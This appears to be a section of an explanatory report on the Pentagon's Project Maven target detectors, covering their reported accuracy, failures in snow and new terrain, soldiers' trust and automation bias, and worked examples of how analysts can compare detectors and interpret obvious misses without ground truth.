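The best-documented military detectors are those of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply computer vision (software that picks out objects in images) to drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers many kinds of intelligence on one map. The detectors mark possible targets with yellow boxes on the user's screen, and analysts review the labels. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates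 that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

### How accurate Maven has been

There are few comparisons between military detectors and people. In one, reported by the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

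These look like hit rates, but without false-alarm rates nobody can calculate d′ from them. A lower threshold might have raised the 60% to 84% while also putting many more boxes around barns. The figures also don't show how well soldiers did in snow. If soldiers still found 84% of the tanks, most of the software's misses in snow were errors on easy cases, but if their rate also fell to 30%, the tanks were hard for everyone to find in snow.

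A detector can be worse than a person and still help. If the soldier's 84% and the software's 60% are hit rates, and their errors are independent, the two together would find about 94% of tanks (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). If the software's rate were 30% and the soldier's still 84%, they would find about 89%. How many false alarms this would add is unknown.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, the models failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and did not recognise objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%. They rose again after the Americans collected new satellite images,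 including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models, but this took time.

A column of tanks on a main road is probably about as easy to detect as a military target gets, so many of the failures in Ukraine were presumably errors on easy cases. Manson's account doesn't establish this, because it gives no figures for how well people did on the same images. She reports that Maven's team struggled to test its models partly because it had no human baseline. Team members also argued that comparing the software with people was unfair, since software can scan far more territory and pass on what it finds for a person to check.

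The ground truth was also unreliable. Volunteers from the armed services labelled the early images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them in frustration. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect detector scores only 95%.

Other evidence is more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the software recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss trials in Afghanistan in which the software began to pick up people whom human screeners had not seen on the video. These would be successes on hard cases, but an analyst without ground truth may not recognise them as such. The percentages are not directly comparable because they cover different objects and terrain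 and may not measure the same thing.

Reports from 2026 cover speed more than accuracy. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, but gives no accuracy figures. Secrecy is part of the reason. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University paper on how an Army corps helped to develop the platform, omits details of how the platform is used because it is operational. Manson says the public still needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not.

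In March 2026, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in a US strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people, but gave no finding. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) analysed early experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths are a poor measure of a detector, though, because they also depend on how many strikes commanders order, where, and under what rules.

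### Confidence of 90%, accuracy of 25%

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, describes a test of an experimental target recogniser that was not in service. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to about 25%, but its reported confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

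A model trained on too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others can fail when the viewpoint changes. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls this brittleness. Armed forces are especially vulnerable to it because they may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very few pictures of enemy missiles from other angles.

Here the confidence scores would not have warned a user, but the errors could have, if the user could recognise them. Suppose a user thinks the program is equally likely to be 90% or 25% accurate. An error is 7.5 times as likely if the program is 25% accurate, so after one error the user should be 88% sure that it is, and after two errors in a row, 98% sure. A user who lost nearly all trust in the program after two obvious mistakes would have been right to do so.

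### What users have reported

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but was later won over. He eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had flagged them. Manson also says that the number of targets the system could process rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000 after large language models were added, and that users have less and less chance to check them.

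This is one man's experience, and he may never have seen the software miss anything obvious. But his scepticism turned into something closer to automation bias, the reverse of what happened to most of the Fort Sill students.

The US Army has begun to study soldiers' trust in AI more systematically. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data collected from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events ranging from a table-top war game to live fire. The systems were mainly armed drones and four-legged robots. At one event, three groups each used a drone, with different levels of success, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after using the drone. This design could show how trust falls after failures, but the paper is about methods and doesn't report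 such results.

The researchers also recorded soldiers' discussions, some of them in a classified space. They were still analysing the recordings, and the paper includes none of the soldiers' comments. A statistical analysis grouped the questionnaire answers into four factors, one of which made little sense, and the researchers concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly.

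Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a multitasking simulator. Automation that was 70% or 90% reliable could do parts of the work. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow its prompts when their mental workload was higher. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link with trust. But if analysts respond to workload in the same way, the busiest will be the most likely to accept a detector's boxes, whether or not they trust it.

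A unit's rules also matter. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) see a bias towards the machine in the Army's management of its Patriot missile system, and a bias towards the human in the Navy's management of its AEGIS combat system. They consider both biases risks. An obvious miss might therefore change what analysts do in one unit but not in another.

The public record lacks evidence on image analysts themselves. The targeter, the infantry soldiers and the aviators all did other jobs, so their experience does not show how carefully analysts search images where a detector has drawn no box, or whether they search differently after it misses a tank in the open.

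### What an analyst can see without ground truth

Without ground truth, an analyst notices that a detector missed a vehicle only if they can find the vehicle themselves. This can make the better of two detectors look worse.

Suppose a month's images contain 1,000 vehicles, of which 700 are easy to find and 300 are hard. The analyst working alone would find 99% of the easy vehicles and 40% of the hard ones. Detector A finds 90% of the easy vehicles and 70% of the hard ones, while Detector B finds 99% and 30%.

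| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy vehicles missed, out of 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Hard vehicles missed, out of 300 | 90 | 210 |
| All misses | 160 | 217 |
| Misses that the analyst notices | 105 | 91 |
| Vehicles that the analyst and the detector find together | 945 | 874 |

The analyst notices about 105 of A's misses (0.99 × 70 + 0.40 × 90) and about 91 of B's (0.99 × 7 + 0.40 × 210). B therefore looks better to the analyst, though it misses 57 more vehicles than A. With A, about 55 vehicles escape both the analyst and the detector, compared with about 126 with B. Working alone, the analyst would find 813 vehicles, so A adds 132 and B adds 61.

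The example assumes that the analyst searches every image as carefully as they would without a detector and accepts every box around a real vehicle. It ignores false alarms. It also assumes that the analyst's errors are independent of the detector's among the easy vehicles and, separately, among the hard ones.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because both the detector and the analyst probably miss the best-hidden vehicles. In the extreme case, the analyst also misses every hard vehicle that A misses, and B's misses overlap with the analyst's as much as possible. A still looks worse, because the analyst notices about 69 of its misses and 37 of B's, but the analyst still finds more vehicles with A, about 909 compared with 820 with B.

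Accepting every correct box would also be difficult. The analyst missed the 132 extra vehicles that A found, and some will still look like empty woodland after a second look. An analyst who has lost trust in A may dismiss these boxes as false alarms. If the analyst dismisses more than about 54% of the 132, the total falls below 874, and the analyst would have done better with B.

An analyst who counted every disagreement against the detector would think even worse of A. A and the analyst disagree about 238 vehicles, 105 that only the analyst found and 132 that only A found. B and the analyst disagree about 152. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) suggests that people judge advisors in roughly this way. In one of its experiments, the researchers varied how often an advisor agreed with participants separately from how accurate the advice was. When participants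 got no feedback, their trust ratings depended on agreement and not on accuracy. Agreement still affected them when they did get feedback.

The analyst could avoid the mistake by counting easy and hard cases separately. The overall count is misleading because easy vehicles make up 85% of the vehicles the analyst finds but only 70% of all vehicles. Of the 120 hard vehicles that the analyst finds, A misses 36 and B misses 84, so their true hit rates on hard vehicles are 70% and 30%.

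For this to work, the analyst has to search each image before the boxes appear, and has to sort vehicles by something they can describe, such as netting or tree cover, rather than by how long each one took to spot. If the analyst and the detector both miss the best-hidden vehicles, the rates come out too high. In the extreme case above, they would be 100% for A and 75% for B, which is far too high for both but still puts them in the right order.

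### When the software chooses the images

Analysts often cannot search every image. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites, so keeping up would take tens of thousands of analysts. CSIS also cites an assessment that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Twenty people can't look at everything themselves, so the software has to direct their attention.

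Suppose that each image contains at most one vehicle and the analyst sees only images with a box. Detector A then finds 840 of the 1,000 vehicles, and the analyst finds none of the 160 it misses, including 70 tanks in plain view. Easy misses did almost no harm when someone searched every image, but now they do as much harm as hard ones.

This can change the choice between detectors, such as A and a new one, C, which finds 99% of the easy vehicles and 60% of the hard ones.

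| | Detector A | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found if the analyst searches every image | 945 | 928 |
| Vehicles found if the analyst sees only images with a box | 840 | 873 |

In most units, analysts probably search some but not all of the unmarked images. If they search a share s of them, the unit finds 840 + 105s vehicles with A and 873 + 55s with C, so A is better only if s is above about two thirds. A unit that considers its detector's obvious misses embarrassing but harmless should therefore check what share of the unmarked images its analysts actually search.

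A supervisor could have analysts search a random 5% of the unmarked images. In this example, they would find about five of A's misses a month and about three of C's. Those counts are too small to tell the detectors apart in one month, but they would add up over a year. Without outside information, these searches are also the only way anyone in the unit would learn of easy misses.

### When an obvious miss should cost a detector its trust

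The detectors discussed so far had fixed hit rates. Maven's hit rates changed when its models moved from the desert to the Philippines, and again in Ukraine. A miss on an easy case may be the first sign that conditions no longer match the training data.

Suppose that 2% of the 700 easy vehicles, or 14, appear in conditions that a detector can't handle. If it detects 30% of them, the top of the range that Manson reports from Ukraine, it misses about 10. Under normal conditions, B misses 1% of the other 686, or about 7, so when B misses an easy vehicle, there is a 59% chance that conditions have changed. A misses 10% of the 686, or about 69, so when A misses an easy vehicle, the chance is only 13%.

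The same miss should therefore reduce trust in B much more than trust in A. B hardly ever makes such mistakes, so the miss is stronger evidence that something is wrong with it. An analyst can't judge an obvious miss properly without knowing how often the detector makes one when it is working normally.

A miss on a hard vehicle is much weaker evidence of changed conditions than a miss on an easy one. If A misses 30% of hard vehicles normally and 85% in conditions it can't cope with, a miss on a hard vehicle raises the chance of changed conditions from 2% to only about 5%.

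How likely a change was to begin with also matters:

| Chance beforehand that conditions have changed | After an easy miss by B | After an easy miss by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (same terrain, same software, same season) | 7% | 1% |
| 2% | 59% | 13% |
| 20% (first snow, new theatre or new software version) | 95% | 64% |

An analyst can treat one missed tank as an ordinary error when conditions are familiar, but a miss in new conditions, such as the first morning of snow, is a good reason to stop relying on the detector until someone has checked it.

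Checking is quick if there are other easy vehicles nearby. If B finds the next three easy vehicles under the same conditions, the chance that conditions have changed falls from 59% to about 4%. If it also misses the next one, the chance rises to 99%. These figures assume that a change affects all easy vehicles alike. If only one type is affected, the three checks have to use that type.

A detector can also fail because something has broken. Manson mentions that a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking on a drone boat that has only one camera. An analyst watching the same feed would see the smear and know the cause. A software fault wouldn't be visible in the feed, and an easy miss may be the only symptom.

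A sharp fall in trust is therefore sometimes correct, even when the detector's overall record is good, and not every such fall should be called disuse. But the distrust should be limited to the source of the problem, such as snow or a new software version, and should end when the problem does, even if trust tends to return slowly.

### Results by human difficulty, object and conditions

The examples show that a unit needs more than one overall accuracy figure before it relies on a detector. To choose between A, B and C, a buyer needs to know their hit rates on easy and hard vehicles and how many unmarked images analysts will search. To interpret an obvious miss, an analyst needs to know how often the detector normally misses easy vehicles.

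A developer could get these figures by sorting the test images by how well unaided analysts do on them, then counting the detector's errors separately for each type of object and for conditions such as snow, forest and viewing angle. This was impossible for Maven's early models because Maven had no human baseline. The Air Force test shows why viewing angle should be included.

There is little direct evidence that analysts make better decisions with such figures. The closest evidence is Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that the black-box presentation improved people's choices only when they knew which problems were hard for people. That is encouraging, but the study used mathematics problems and three-cent rewards.

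Splitting the results also makes each figure less certain. If a detector finds 15 of 50 hard vehicles in snow, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. If it finds all 100 easy vehicles in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Whether that rate is 1% or 3% makes a considerable difference when interpreting a miss.

The main risk is that a precise number looks more general than it is. An analyst who reads that a detector finds 99% of easy vehicles may expect the same rate in terrain where nobody has tested it. The table should give the date, software version and terrain of each test, and mark untested combinations as untested, because a blank cell is too easy to overlook.

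### Logged errors and later ground truth

A unit could also log the detector's errors and check a sample of images against later evidence, such as a clearer image, data from another sensor or a report from someone on the ground. Maven draws on many kinds of sensor, so some of this evidence should already exist. The sample has to include images where the detector drew no boxes, or the log will contain false alarms but hardly any misses.

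Strikes alone are a bad source of ground truth because they show only what was at the places the detector marked, not which vehicles it missed. The assessment of a strike also has to be independent of the detector. In Ukraine, Maven's models could not tell whether a tank still had its turret, so using the same models to assess a strike would have repeated their errors.

The best evidence that collecting failures helps is that Maven's scores recovered in Ukraine, though the recovery came from a large effort to gather new images rather than from a routine log. Analysts also need to learn the results, or they will go on judging the detector by how often it agrees with them.

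Requiring analysts to log a detector's errors may lower their trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people who corrected a detector's boxes came to trust it less. Participants who saw the detector's accuracy improve agreed more strongly that it was using their feedback correctly than those who saw no improvement. A unit might therefore partly offset the loss of trust by telling analysts what the developer changed in response to the log.

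A log that contains only the errors analysts notice can also raise trust too far. Suppose A's developer used the log to eliminate the 105 misses that the analyst noticed, and no others. On the same 1,000 vehicles, A would then find 945. The analyst and the old version together also found 945, so the repair would not increase the total as long as the analyst kept searching. But the analyst would no longer notice any misses and might conclude that the detector was perfect, although it still missed 54 of the 300 hard vehicles.

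### Failure patterns in training

Soldiers could also learn a detector's known failures before they use it. In 2026, Army instructors were developing a standardised eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who would operate Maven, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. An hour of the course would be enough to show trainees images of tanks in snow, tanks without turrets and vehicles against green backgrounds, with any boxes that an earlier model drew.

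Kahn and colleagues argue that misunderstanding a system's capabilities contributes significantly to harm, and they recommend qualification standards for what users understand. They cite research that found a little familiarity with a technology can produce overconfidence. Another study found that drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed the same trust in others that might be less capable. When Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in 2023 to keep drivers attentive, it provided a written summary that users could skip, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore.

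A soldier who trains on a model that works well in the desert may make the same mistake as those drivers when the unit moves elsewhere. Training on a poor model could lead to the opposite mistake, so the course would need updating whenever the software changes.

At Fort Sill, explaining why the aid might err raised trust in it whether or not the aid deserved it, and the same could happen with a detector already in use. Trainees given a list of known failures may also assume the list is complete, and so not suspect that the detector has missed a tank in fog if the list doesn't mention fog.

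Instructors can test for both problems. Before and after the course, they could show trainees new images and ask which vehicles the detector will miss. If the trainees' trust rises but their predictions get no better, the course has only reassured them. The test should include a kind of failure that the course left out, such as missing a new type of vehicle, to see whether trainees find those vehicles when the detector draws no box around them.
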